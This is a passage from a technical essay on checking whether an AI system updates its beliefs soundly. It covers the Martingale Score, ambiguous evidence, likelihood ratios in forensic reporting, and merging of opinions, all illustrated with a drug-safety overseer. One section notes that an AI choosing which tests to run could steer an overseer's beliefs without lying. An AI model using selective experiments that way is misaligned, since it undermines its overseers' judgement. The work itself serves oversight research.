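A positive score need not mean bad updating, even with perfect access to a model's beliefs. A system might say 60% on questions whose answer is yes 90% of the time, and 40% on questions whose answer is yes 10% of the time. It then sees decisive evidence and correctly moves to 100% or 0%. Its average belief rises from 60% to 90% on the first group and falls from 40% to 10% on the second. The change in belief therefore goes from −0.3 to +0.3 as the prior goes from 0.4 to 0.6. The slope, which is the Martingale Score, is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, about thirty times the average on ChangeMyView.

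The system's fault is that its prior was underconfident. When the evidence is decisive, the average change across questions given the same prior probability equals the share whose answer was yes, minus that probability. The score then measures only whether the priors were calibrated. An overconfident prior gives a negative score, which can cancel the positive score from real entrenchment and so hide it.

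A system can also score zero and still update badly. The stubborn person He et al. use to introduce their subject, who refuses to be shown wrong, would score exactly zero if their beliefs never changed. A system that adds 10 percentage points to every belief regardless of the evidence would also score zero, because the regression assigns a constant shift to $\beta_0$, which the score leaves out.

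He and colleagues cite Molavi as showing that the martingale property is the "defining characteristic" of Bayesian rationality. This is true of the agent's own expectations, but their regression uses the frequencies in the data. Molavi's main result is that agents who update soundly can fail that kind of test in almost any way if their model of the signals is wrong. He and colleagues acknowledge that a single update in favour of the prior may be justified, and they rely on averaging over many questions to expose a bias. But averaging removes only the effect of luck, so an error that the prior makes on every question would remain.

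Engineers sometimes take a failed martingale test as evidence of wrong assumptions rather than faulty updating. *Martingale Tests for Model Misspecification in Bayesian Sequence Prediction* (2026) uses these tests to monitor Context Tree Weighting, a Bayesian method for predicting the next item in a sequence. Because the method is built to update by Bayes' rule, a failed test points to its modelling assumptions. With a language model, we don't know whether the updating or the assumptions are sound, and the test checks both at once.

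Accuracy provides the best evidence that He and colleagues found a real fault. They measured it with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. When models reasoned step by step on forecasting questions, a Martingale Score near zero went with a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, while a Martingale Score of 0.04 went with one slightly worse. The imaginary system with timid priors would show the reverse pattern, since it ends with perfect accuracy. Timid priors followed by good updates therefore probably don't explain all of the positive Martingale Scores on forecasting questions. They may explain part, because beliefs also moved slightly closer to the truth on average as the models reasoned.

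This argument requires known outcomes, but the Martingale Score was attractive because it would work without them. He et al. report that they could not demonstrate the score's link with accuracy in peer review, which they attribute to noisy acceptance decisions. ChangeMyView, where the scores for step-by-step reasoning were highest, has no correct answers to check against. An overseer could reasonably use the score there as a warning, but it wouldn't establish that the updating was at fault.

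### Ambiguous evidence

In the cases discussed so far, a predictable change in belief could be rational only if someone other than the agent predicted it. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, argues that agents can sometimes predict changes in their own beliefs and still be rational. For example, in 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. Most Oxford students accepted a certain philosophical distinction and most Harvard students rejected it, so Cohen could predict his future opinion from his choice, even though the choice was not evidence about the distinction. Economists and philosophers have built many models in which Bayesians disagree more after seeing the same evidence, but in these models only a better-informed outsider can predict which way each person's opinion will move. Dorst concludes in *Polarization is Not (Standard)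 Bayesian* that a rational explanation of predictable polarization has to go beyond such models.

Dorst's alternative depends on ambiguous evidence, which he defines as evidence that leaves a rational person unsure what it is rational to believe. In his example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make an English word. A fair coin toss determined whether it can, so she starts at 50%. If there is a word, she finds it half the time and becomes certain. If she doesn't find one, she may wonder whether she has missed something obvious. Dorst supposes that an unfound word still leaves subtle hints in the string, and that a rational Haley responds to them without being sure they are there. When she finds no word, her probability that there is one rises to 2/3 if she has missed a word and falls to 1/3 if there is none.

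Her expected future probability is

$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac{7}{12}$$

or about 58%, so the martingale property fails. Yet Haley has every reason to welcome the update. It lowers her expected Brier score from 0.25 to about 0.08. Dorst proves that when evidence is never ambiguous, an agent should expect an update to improve its decisions (or at least not worsen them) exactly when the update has the martingale property. With ambiguity, the two come apart. A series of updates, each of which the agent expects to improve its accuracy, can then carry it predictably towards one side.

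The standard Bayesian reply is that failing to find a word is also evidence. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* points out that a Bayesian can have a prior over every combination of whether there is a word and whether she finds it. Haley assigns probability 1/4 to a word she finds, 1/4 to a word she misses and 1/2 to no word. If her search fails, she rules out the first possibility, and her probability that there is a word falls to 1/3. Her average future belief is therefore 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3, which equals her original 50%.

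Dorst discusses this calculation and objects that it ignores the hints. Following it would give Haley an expected Brier score of about 0.17, twice as high as with his update. But on his numbers, Haley's rational probability is 2/3 only if there is a word, so anyone who saw her report 2/3 and trusted her to be rational could be certain that there was one. She can't draw this conclusion herself because she doubts whether 2/3 is the rational response. The main dispute is whether that doubt can be rational. Salow (2018), whom Dorst credits as an inspiration, argues in the opposite direction, treating predictable polarization as a reason to deny that evidence can be ambiguous in this sense.

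An AI that searches for a flaw in a proof, or for a reason to doubt a laboratory report, is in much the same position as Haley. Dorst also argues that confirmation bias can be rational when people's prior beliefs make it easier for them to spot flaws in opposing arguments. A model that spotted flaws in this way would move further towards the view it already favoured and would get a positive Martingale Score. But Dorst's defence applies only to updates that the agent can expect to improve accuracy. In the forecasting results, the more entrenched combinations were less accurate, which counts against excusing the models this way.

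### Removing the uncertainty about the prior

Experimenters can locate errors in updating more directly when they know the prior. *From Prompts to Posteriors* wrote the prior into the prompt, and *BASIL* computed what each stated prior implied. He et al. also cite Qiu et al. (2025), who found that language models failed to update their beliefs about a user's preferences as a Bayesian would over several rounds of interaction. One remedy researchers have proposed is training models to imitate an ideal Bayesian's predictions.

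The test can also use the model's own expectations instead of the frequencies in the world. Suppose a language model has seen some coin flips and gives the next one a 60% chance of landing heads. The experimenter adds a head to the record and asks for a new prediction, then replaces the head with a tail and asks again. The average of the two new predictions, weighted 60 to 40, should be 60%. A biased prior cannot cause a failure, because the weights come from the model. This version of the test suits data whose order carries no information, such as flips of the same coin. Falck and colleagues (2024) based a test of language models on the martingale property, and He and colleagues cite that work as refuting the hypothesis that the models learn from examples in a prompt as a Bayesian would.

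For the liver test, the overseer would need the AI's probability for each result and its belief after each one, which is the plan that Bohren and Hauser's conditions require. With longer evidence, such as a full laboratory report, nobody can list every possibility, but a language model can write sample reports in proportion to how likely it finds them. The overseer can then add each report to a fresh copy of the conversation and average the resulting beliefs. A clear difference between that average and the AI's original belief would count against its updating whatever its prior, provided that the samples reflect what it expects. A pass would be evidence only about the kinds of report that the AI wrote.

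## Checking an update from a different prior

An overseer who can read the same evidence as the AI can check its reasoning more directly than by watching how its beliefs move. The overseer can work out what the AI would have concluded if it had started from the overseer's prior, and compare that with their own conclusion. This is easiest when the two share a signal model and disagree only about the hypotheses' prior probabilities, as the AI and the physician do in the drug example.

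### The conversion formula

By Bayes' rule, each agent's posterior on a hypothesis is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. If the two share a signal model, the second factor is the same for both and cancels when we divide one posterior by the other. This leaves

$$\text{overseer's posterior}(H) \propto \text{AI's posterior}(H) \times \frac{\text{overseer's prior}(H)}{\text{AI's prior}(H)}$$

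where the symbol ∝ means that we still have to rescale the results so that they sum to 1.

After the positive test, the AI gives 80% to "harmful" and 20% to "harmless". Its priors were 50% for each, while the physician's were 10% for "harmful" and 90% for "harmless". Dividing the physician's priors by the AI's gives ratios of 0.2 and 1.8. Multiplying the AI's updated probabilities by these ratios gives 0.16 and 0.36, which sum to 0.52. Dividing 0.16 by 0.52 gives about a 31% probability of harm, the same figure the physician reached from the test itself.

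Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, prove that this conversion holds for any finite number of hypotheses and any test. The formula doesn't include the test, so the overseer can use the formula without knowing what the test was or how it came out. But both parties must give positive probability to the same hypotheses, and they must agree on the chance of each test result under each hypothesis about the drug. If they disagree about those chances, one party's posteriors no longer determine the other's.

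The physician can use the formula to catch a mistake if she can read the test herself. Suppose the AI overreacts and reports 90%. The products are then 0.18 and 0.18, and the converted figure is 50%. She got 31% from the test, so either one of them has updated wrongly or they don't share a signal model. If she can't read the test, she has only the 50%, which includes the AI's error, and she has to take it on trust. An overseer can therefore use the formula to check the AI's updating only where they could have done the same update themselves.

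It also doesn't protect the overseer from an AI that chooses which tests to run. Alonso and Câmara studied when someone can influence a person with a different prior by choosing an experiment. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects from it. The benefit may be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, while the more optimistic bureaucrat gives them 10%, 40% and 50% and so expects 1.7. The politician expects that a pilot study revealing the exact benefit would reduce his effort to 1.1 on average. She expects more effort if the study reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his expectation falls to 1.5, and if it isn't, his expectation rises to 1.83. She thinks there is a 90% chance that it isn't, so she expects his effort to rise to 1.8 on average.

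Both of them update soundly, and nobody lies. Alonso and Câmara prove that when the response depends on an expected value in this way and there are at least three states, the politician can find such an experiment for almost every pair of priors. However, *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, roughly, each of two people with different priors expects a more informative experiment to bring the other's belief closer to their own prior, as the AI and the physician both do with the liver test. The politician's study works against this usual, more reassuring tendency because she chose what it would leave hidden.

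### Reporting likelihood ratios

The conversion formula requires the AI's prior, but an overseer wouldn't need it if the AI reported its likelihood ratio. The physician can multiply her own odds by the AI's ratio of 4, as before, and a colleague who started at 30% can multiply odds of 3 to 7 by the same ratio and get 63%. The AI doesn't need to know their priors either, so it can give the same ratio to any number of people who disagree with each other.

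Forensic scientists have used this method for decades. Jurors form different views of a defendant based on the rest of the case. A DNA expert is not supposed to judge guilt, but can say how many times more probable the DNA profile is if it came from the defendant than if it came from someone else. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* (2022) lists the Royal Statistical Society and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes among the supporters of this approach. ISO's international standard on forensic interpretation, *Forensic sciences* (2025), covers opinions based on human judgement as well as those based on statistical models. *Best practice for forensic anthropology reporting*, a statement by a European professional society, describes the standard's method as the likelihood-ratio framework.

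A likelihood ratio applies only to the two hypotheses the expert compared, but courts have mistaken it for the answer to a different question. In Australia, a court convicted Farah Jama of rape because his DNA profile matched a swab from the alleged victim. Investigators later found that his DNA had contaminated the swab in the hospital's examination room. The match was good evidence that the DNA was his, but poor evidence about how it got there. Kennedy and Champod (2026), in *Current state*, use the case to argue that scientists should also help courts assess how DNA got where it was found, which they acknowledge is harder. Laboratories have databases and tested methods for identifying whose DNA they have found, but an opinion on how it got there depends much more on the circumstances of the case and the scientist's judgement.

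European bodies recommend formal evaluation when the route by which DNA arrived matters to the case, but SWGDAM, a US working group on DNA analysis, considers such reporting "in its Present Form" unsuitable for American criminal courts. American scientists are still asked in court how the DNA arrived. In a survey of 54 people that Kennedy and Champod cite, 53% said they would answer in general terms, often by saying that one scenario was more probable than another. Calling one scenario more probable is a statement about posteriors, which a scientist can't make without a prior of their own.

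Experts can also overstate their ratios. Face examiners compare photographs and report in phrases such as "strong support", which some forensic scales equate with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, calculated ratios from examiners' responses to pairs of photographs already known to show the same person or different people. In the largest study they reanalysed, the highest ratio was about 27, for a pair that 30 of 57 examiners had rated as strong support. That study had only 20 pairs, chosen partly for their difficulty, so easier cases might justify larger ratios. But 27 is far enough below 1,000 to make an overseer cautious about any ratio that an expert or an AI has not checked against known answers.

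An overseer can check this by treating the expert's verdict as the evidence. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023) divides the share of same-source comparisons that received a given verdict by the share of different-source comparisons that received it. If an AI flags 80% of drugs known to be harmful and 20% of drugs known to be harmless, its flag has a likelihood ratio of 4, however it reached its verdicts. This ratio does not depend on the proportion of harmful drugs in the test set, but it does depend on the kind of harmful drug, since an AI may catch severe damage easily and miss mild damage.

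### When a hypothesis covers several possibilities

Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object to experts giving jurors likelihood ratios at all. Under Bayesian theory, each person multiplies their own prior odds by their own likelihood ratio, and the theory doesn't justify using an expert's ratio instead. Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, reply that nobody recommends using an expert's ratio blindly. Experts explain their ratio, lawyers cross-examine them, and jurors may accept, reject or adapt it. This answers the objection as far as court practice goes, but it doesn't explain how jurors would know what to adapt. Sometimes they can't use the expert's ratio even if they accept everything the expert says about the evidence.

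Suppose researchers give the drug to ten animals, and three fall ill. The AI and the overseer agree that if the drug is harmless, each animal has a 20% chance of falling ill, perhaps because laboratory animals often fall ill even without the drug. The AI thinks a harmful drug would make the chance 80%. The overseer thinks a harmful drug could make it either 30% or 80%, and considers these equally likely.

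| Chance that each animal falls ill | Probability of 3 ill out of 10 | AI's label | Overseer's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.201 | Harmless | Harmless |
| 30% | 0.267 | Not considered | Harmful (half the weight) |
| 80% | 0.0008 | Harmful | Harmful (half the weight) |

For the AI, the likelihood ratio of harmful to harmless is 0.0008 / 0.201, or about 0.004. The overseer averages 0.267 and 0.0008 to get 0.134, so the overseer's ratio is about 0.66. So the AI sees the result as overwhelming evidence that the drug is harmless, but the overseer sees it as weak evidence. They agree on every number in the second column and disagree only about how to divide the probability of "harmful" among its possibilities, which is a difference in priors.

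Lund and Iyer write the general case as

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{harmful}_i)}{\sum_j v_j \, P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{harmless}_j)}$$

where the weights $w_i$ show how an agent divides the probability of "harmful" among its possibilities, and $v_j$ does the same for "harmless". The weights stop mattering only if every possibility on the same side makes the evidence equally probable.

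If an overseer who started at 10% used the AI's ratio here, they would go down to 0.04%, when their own beliefs imply 6.9%. The conversion formula also fails. If we apply it to "harmful" and "harmless", it gives the same wrong answer, because the overseer and the AI don't share a signal model for "harmful". If we split "harmful" into its two possibilities, we would have to divide by the AI's prior for a 30% illness rate, which is zero.

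Even for one person, the likelihood ratio for the same result can change. After the first ten animals, almost all of the overseer's remaining probability of harm is on the 30% rate, because three illnesses would be very surprising at 80%. If three of another ten animals fall ill, the overseer's likelihood ratio is about 1.32, so the result that first counted against harm now counts in favour of it. This is sound updating, but someone who thought that each result had one fixed weight would see a contradiction.

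Courts face the same problem when the alternative to the defendant is "someone else", who could be a stranger or a brother. A brother's DNA is much more likely to match, so a juror who suspects the brother should use a smaller likelihood ratio than one who doesn't. How common a profile is can also vary between population groups. SWGDAM's *Guidelines for Reporting Likelihood Ratios* give an example in which the ratios for three groups are 4.0, 1.0 and 0.10, and tell a laboratory that reports only one figure to report 0.10. This protects the defendant, but 0.10 is too low for a juror who has good reason to think the culprit came from the first group.

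Gittelson and colleagues recommend settling the hypotheses in advance, ideally in discussion with both sides. An overseer could likewise ask the AI what it means by "harmful" before anyone runs the test. It would be better to ask for the probability of the evidence under each specific possibility, as in the second column of the table. The overseer can then apply any weights, including weights on possibilities that the AI considers absurd. For the animals, the AI could give one formula for every illness rate, since the chance of three illnesses in ten is proportional to $r^3(1-r)^7$ if each animal falls ill with probability $r$. No such formula exists for a long document or an argument, because there are too many possibilities to list.

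When the list can't be complete, an expert can still show how much the choices matter. Lund and Iyer propose recalculating the ratio under progressively looser assumptions and reporting the range at each stage, which they call an uncertainty pyramid. When they tried this with glass fragments from a suspect's clothing and a broken window, models that all fitted the same measurements gave substantially different ratios. In the animal example, the range would run from 0.004, if "harmful" always means 80%, to 1.33, if it always means 30%. The overseer would learn that the result could support either conclusion, which the AI's single figure doesn't show. Gittelson and colleagues agree that this is good practice, but warn that varying the statistical model often captures only a small part of the possible variation. And the range would reach 1.33 only if someone thought of the 30% rate.

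The overseer and the AI may disagree about the second column too, for example if one of them doubts the laboratory's honesty. More evidence may not settle such a disagreement.

### When the overseer does not know the prior

An overseer who shares the AI's signal model can check its updating without knowing its prior, provided they can show one copy of the AI a positive liver test and another copy a negative one. A positive result multiplies the odds by 4 and a negative one divides them by 4, so whatever the prior was, the odds after the positive result should be 16 times the odds after the negative one. An AI that reports 90% and 36% passes, since its odds are 9 and 0.56. An AI that reports 90% and 10% has overreacted, since its odds differ by a factor of 81.

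This check misses any error that shifts both answers by the same factor. An AI that starts at 50% but treats every test result, positive or negative, as twice as suggestive of harm as it should will also give two answers whose odds differ by a factor of 16. Those answers are the same as those of an AI that starts at 67% and updates correctly. To tell the two AIs apart, the overseer would also need the AI's stated prior.

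The shared signal model is essential, because without one an overseer can learn as little from a record of beliefs as in Molavi's analysis. *Learning under Diverse World Views* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2019) reaches a similar result for agents who see the same facts and know exactly how the full set of facts determines the answer, but may have any prior over those facts.

Human experts are harder to run twice, and their evidence is often private. Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, ask how much people can learn from such experts over a series of different questions. Each expert has a fixed "perspective", which is the average answer they expect before seeing any evidence. On each question, the expert receives private evidence and reports an opinion that combines the two:

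$$\text{opinion} = \frac{\text{perspective} + \pi \times \text{evidence}}{1 + \pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the precision of the evidence, or 1 divided by the variance of its error. The model scales the questions so that the prior has a precision of 1. Suppose the question is how much a drug raises a liver enzyme, and an expert whose evidence also has a precision of 1 reports 4 units. Because the two precisions are equal, the expert's opinion is halfway between their perspective and their evidence. An observer who knows that the perspective is 3 can infer that the evidence pointed to 5. If the perspective could be anywhere from 1 to 5, the evidence could have pointed anywhere from 3 to 7.

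What the observer recovers therefore has two sources of error, and its variance is

$$\frac{1}{\pi} + \frac{1}{\pi^2 v}$$

where $v$ is the precision of the observer's belief about the expert's perspective. The first term is the error in the expert's evidence, and the second comes from not knowing the expert's perspective.

Suppose the observer can consult either a familiar expert, whose perspective they know exactly and whose evidence has a precision of 1, or a stranger whose evidence has a precision of 2. The familiar expert's error variance is 1. The stranger's is $1/2 + 1/(4v)$, where $v$ is the precision of the observer's belief about the stranger's perspective. The observer should therefore prefer the familiar expert, despite the weaker evidence, if $v$ is below 1/2, which corresponds to a standard deviation above about 1.4 units. In general, if the familiar expert's evidence has precision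 $a$ and the stranger's has a higher precision $b$, the stranger is the better choice only if $v$ exceeds $a/(b(b-a))$.

A large enough advantage in evidence can make up for a poorly understood prior. If the stranger's evidence is ten times as precise as the familiar expert's, the observer should prefer the stranger unless the standard deviation is above about 9.5 units, because the stranger's opinion then depends almost entirely on the evidence. The observer also doesn't need an expert who shares their perspective. An expert with extreme but familiar views is more useful than an equally informed moderate whose views the observer has to guess.

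The observer also learns something about the expert's perspective from each report, especially when the observer has good evidence on the question and the expert has little, because the expert's opinion then mostly reflects their prior. With precisions between 1 and 2, a report adds at least 0.25 and at most 0.75 to $v$. An overseer who wants to learn an AI's prior should therefore ask it about subjects that the overseer knows well and the AI knows little about, even though the overseer would normally have least reason to consult it on these.

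People who consult whoever is most useful today may never do this. In Sethi and Yildiz's model, observers who start out understanding everyone reasonably well eventually consult the best-informed expert on every question. Those who start below the threshold for $v$ can settle permanently on a few familiar experts and ignore better-informed ones. In the example with precisions between 1 and 2, an observer whose initial $v$ is below about 0.07 never switches from the first expert they consult. An overseer could get stuck with an old AI model in the same way, because they know its habits but not its successor's. To avoid this, they would have to ask the newer model some questions while its answers are still hard to interpret.

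The model assumes that experts report honestly, keep the same perspective from question to question, and have evidence of known precision. Retraining an AI could change its perspective, which the overseer would then have to learn again. The precision of its evidence may be even harder to establish, since an AI's answer can draw on anything in its training data. Even an overseer who knew the prior perfectly would misread a report without also knowing that precision. If the expert who reported 4 units has a perspective of 3 but evidence with a precision of only 0.25, the evidence pointed to 8 units, not 5.

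## When shared evidence brings opinions together

An overseer who can't determine an AI's prior might hope that it will matter less as the two see more of the same evidence. Leonard Savage held in 1954 that a Bayesian who gives the truth a positive probability will eventually learn it, as long as the evidence is informative. If that were always so, disagreement that persisted after a long run of shared evidence would show that somebody was updating badly. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, argue that the idea that shared evidence brings opinions together is much less secure than economists have assumed, though it works well in simple cases.

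Suppose the overseer and the AI want to know what share of patients taking the drug will develop raised liver enzymes. The overseer starts as if they had already seen one case among ten patients, and the AI as if it had seen five among ten. Statisticians write these priors as Beta(1,9) and Beta(5,5). With a Beta(*a*,*b*) prior, the estimate after *k* cases among *n* patients is

$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

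| Patients | Cases | Overseer's estimate | AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.282 | 0.318 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.298 | 0.302 |

The gap is 4/(*n* + 10) however many cases turn up. It shrinks as *n* grows, even if the overseer and the AI never exchange opinions or learn each other's priors.

### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that opinions come together far beyond simple rates. Let *P* be the overseer's probabilities for every possible endless sequence of observations, and *Q* the AI's. After *n* shared observations, we can measure their disagreement by the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event *E* in the future:

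$$d_n = \max_E \left| P(E \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(E \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \right|$$

In QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, the theorem requires *Q* to be absolutely continuous with respect to *P*, which means the AI must give zero probability to every event the overseer considers to have zero probability. If this holds, $d_n$ shrinks to zero with probability 1 under *Q*.

Merging is guaranteed under the AI's probabilities, but not necessarily under the overseer's. Suppose the AI is sure that the rate is 30%, while the overseer gives that a probability of 0.1% and is otherwise sure that the rate is 75%. The AI is certain that the overseer's forecasts will approach 30%. The overseer is 99.9% sure that the AI will keep forecasting 30% forever while they keep forecasting 75%. For both to be certain of merging, they must give zero probability to exactly the same events.

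The proof follows a ratio: the probability *Q* gave the record so far, divided by the probability *P* gave it. According to *P*, this ratio has the martingale property, as a sound updater's belief does, and any quantity with that property that can't fall below zero must converge to a finite limit. Absolute continuity ensures that, according to *Q*, the limit is above zero. If the agents kept disagreeing substantially about future events, learning whether those events happened would keep moving the ratio substantially, so it couldn't converge to such a limit. With the two Beta priors and a long-run rate of 30%, the overseer's probability for the record converges to about 0.42 times the AI's.

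Merging in this sense is demanding and can be slow. After 1,000 patients, the estimates in the table differ by less than half a percentage point, but the overseer assigns a probability of about 56% to the long-run rate being below 30%, while the AI assigns about 45%. Reducing the largest gap between their probabilities to one percentage point would take roughly 120,000 patients. QuantEcon simulated two agents with more strongly opposed priors, Beta(1,8) and Beta(8,1), drawing the true rate from the first agent's prior. The largest gap still averaged 0.49 after 500 observations and 0.30 after 2,000. It closed most slowly when the true rate was below 0.4%, which the second agent had considered extremely unlikely.

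Disagreement can also grow before it shrinks, as it did after the positive liver test, and sometimes both agents expect this. In another example from QuantEcon, two agents assign different probabilities to five possibilities. The largest gap between their probabilities is 0.20, and both expect it to grow after the first observation. The gap disappears only after the second observation, which reveals the truth.

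### Why absolute continuity is hard to avoid

The condition covers events that depend on the whole future, so two agents can fail it even if they agree about which finite records are possible. Suppose an AI is certain that the rate is 30% and an overseer is certain that it is 75%. Both give every finite record a positive probability, but the overseer gives zero probability to a long-run share of 30%, which the AI considers certain. The largest gap between their probabilities therefore stays at 1 forever, and their forecasts for the next patient stay 45 percentage points apart. Both are updating soundly, since Bayes' rule never moves an agent away from certainty.

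Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for opinions to merge. It must hold if one agent gives every finite record a positive probability and its predictions merge with another agent's under the other agent's probabilities. Without it, the overseer might give zero probability to an event that the AI considers possible. The overseer would then stay at zero whatever they saw, while the AI would expect to become nearly certain of the event if it were true.

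The theorem also assumes countable additivity, which means that the probability of any one of an endless list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their separate probabilities. Savage's own theory of rational choice doesn't require this. Pomatto and colleagues give an example of agents who satisfy his axioms, start with compatible opinions and still disagree for ever. (They also connect merging to the problem of testing experts who may lie.)

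### A limit on the number of disagreements

Blackwell and Dubins gave no deadline, but a stronger assumption puts a number on how much disagreement to expect. Suppose the overseer's prior gives a weight *w* to the AI's whole predictive model, meaning the probabilities the AI gives to every sequence of observations. The overseer's probability for any sequence is then at least *w* times the AI's:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) \ge w \, Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

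Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln \frac{Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)} \le \ln \frac{1}{w}$$

This inequality holds for every sequence, so it also holds on average when we weight the sequences by the AI's probabilities. The average of the left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence for a whole sequence equals the sum of the expected divergences in each round, a property Liang calls the chain rule. The total expected divergence between the two sets of forecasts under the AI's probabilities is therefore at most $\ln(1/w)$, however many rounds there are.

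Pinsker's inequality lets us turn this into a count. For a yes-or-no question, the divergence in a round is at least twice the squared difference between the forecasts, so a difference of more than 0.1 uses up more than 0.02 of the total. With *w* = 1/1,000, the total is at most $\ln 1000$, or about 6.91. The AI should therefore expect the overseer's forecasts to differ from its own by more than 0.1 in at most about 345 rounds (6.91 / 0.02). Cutting the weight to one in a million only doubles this limit, to about 691. With *w* still at 1/1,000, counting all differences above 0.01 raises the limit a hundredfold, to about 34,500.

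These disagreements may appear late. If the AI's model differs from the overseer's other hypotheses only in its predictions for the third year of treatment, the first two years of data won't bring the AI's and the overseer's opinions closer together.

An overseer can use this result without understanding the AI's model. Before each round, they write down the AI's forecast and their own model's. They start with a weight of 1/1,000 on the AI's forecast and use Bayes' rule to update the weights after each outcome. The weighted average of the two is the overseer's combined forecast. If the AI forecasts 60% every round, the overseer's own model gives 40%, and 60% is correct, the weights will be about equal after 85 rounds. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster's penalty each round is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The total penalty for the combined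 forecast is never more than 6.91 above the AI's, whether or not either model is right.

This method can be slow to adapt to change. If one model has done better for a long time, the other's weight may be so small that it takes just as long to recover. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, show that a single shift in how outcomes arise can leave a standard Bayesian with losses that grow in proportion to time. They suggest a small adjustment to the update that stops any model's weight from vanishing, so that the total loss grows only logarithmically when shifts occur. This adjustment is sensible for an overseer who expects the developers to change the AI.

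### Merging about the near future

Most overseers care more about the next few rounds than about the infinite future. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who studied how players in a repeated game learn to predict each other, defined a weaker form of merging that fits this case. Two agents merge weakly if their forecasts converge for events within any fixed number of rounds ahead.

Weak merging can survive when absolute continuity fails. Suppose the AI is certain that exactly 30% of patients will develop raised enzymes, while the overseer has the Beta(1,9) prior. That prior is spread smoothly over all rates, so it gives zero probability to any exact one. The two will always disagree completely about whether the long-run rate is exactly 30%, but if the AI is right, the overseer's forecast for the next patient still approaches 30%. The total divergence, calculated with the AI's probabilities, has no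 upper limit, but it grows only as half the logarithm of the number of patients. After a million patients it would be about 7, hardly more than the limit for an overseer who gave the AI's model a prior weight of 1/1,000.

Even weak merging needs priors with something in common. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time: The Genericity of Weakly Merging Nowhere* uses the result in its subtitle to criticise theories of learning that rely on Bayes' rule and a few technical conditions. It calls instead for substantive restrictions on beliefs, ideally taken from experiments. In the drug example, the restriction is that both agents treat the patients as interchangeable draws with a single unknown rate. An AI that thought every prime-numbered patient was an exception to this rate could disagree with the overseer for a very long time.

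### The same forecasts with different explanations

Merging concerns predictions of the evidence, but an overseer may care more about what explains the evidence. Suppose the laboratory tests many samples for the liver damage that the drug may cause. A reliable laboratory will find 80% of the tests positive if the drug is harmful and 20% if it is harmless. If the laboratory has swapped its labels, these figures are reversed. The AI is 99% sure that the laboratory is reliable, and the overseer is 99% sure that it has swapped its labels. Both start at 50% on whether the drug is harmful, so they disagree only about the laboratory.

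The results come back 80% positive. Either the drug is harmful and the laboratory is reliable, or the drug is harmless and the labels are swapped. The AI gave the first explanation a prior probability of 0.5 × 0.99 and the second 0.5 × 0.01, so it ends up 99% confident that the drug is harmful. The overseer's priors for the two explanations are reversed, so the overseer ends up 1% confident. More tests can't bring their opinions together, because both explanations predict the same results.

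Yet the two agents always make the same forecast for the next test. Before the first test, each thinks the long-run positive rate is equally likely to be 80% or 20%, and they update these probabilities in the same way. Absolute continuity holds, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies, but it covers their forecasts, not the question they disagree about. Liang similarly notes that when agents are uncertain how signals arise, their forecasts merge, but the data may not identify the state of the world.

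The overseer could settle the dispute by sending the laboratory ten samples of a drug that everyone knows is harmful, even though no number of the original tests could settle it. If eight come back positive and two negative, the likelihood ratio in favour of a reliable laboratory is 4 to the power of 6, or 4,096. This raises the overseer's probability that the laboratory is reliable from 1% to about 98%, and they then have to reverse their interpretation of all the earlier results.

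### Slight doubts about the test

Acemoglu and colleagues show that disagreement can last even between agents who have almost no doubt about how to read the evidence, so lasting disagreement doesn't require an extreme disagreement about the laboratory.

In a version of the example, the AI expects a positive rate of 80% if the drug is harmful and 20% if it is harmless, give or take one percentage point. The overseer expects 75% and 25%, with the same margin. Each also assigns a 1% probability that the rate could be anything, whether or not the drug is harmful. The AI starts with a 50% probability that the drug is harmful, and the overseer starts with 10%.

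Suppose that 80% of the tests are positive, however many the laboratory runs. The AI soon becomes almost certain that the drug is harmful. At first, so does the overseer, because 80% is much closer to 75% than to 25%. But with enough tests, the overseer can tell that the rate isn't within a point of 75%. That leaves only the explanation they had reserved for surprises, under which the results aren't evidence for or against harm.

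| Tests, 80% of them positive | AI's probability of harm | Overseer's probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 98% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 98% |
| 500 | Over 99% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 46% |
| 2,000 | Over 99% | 10% |

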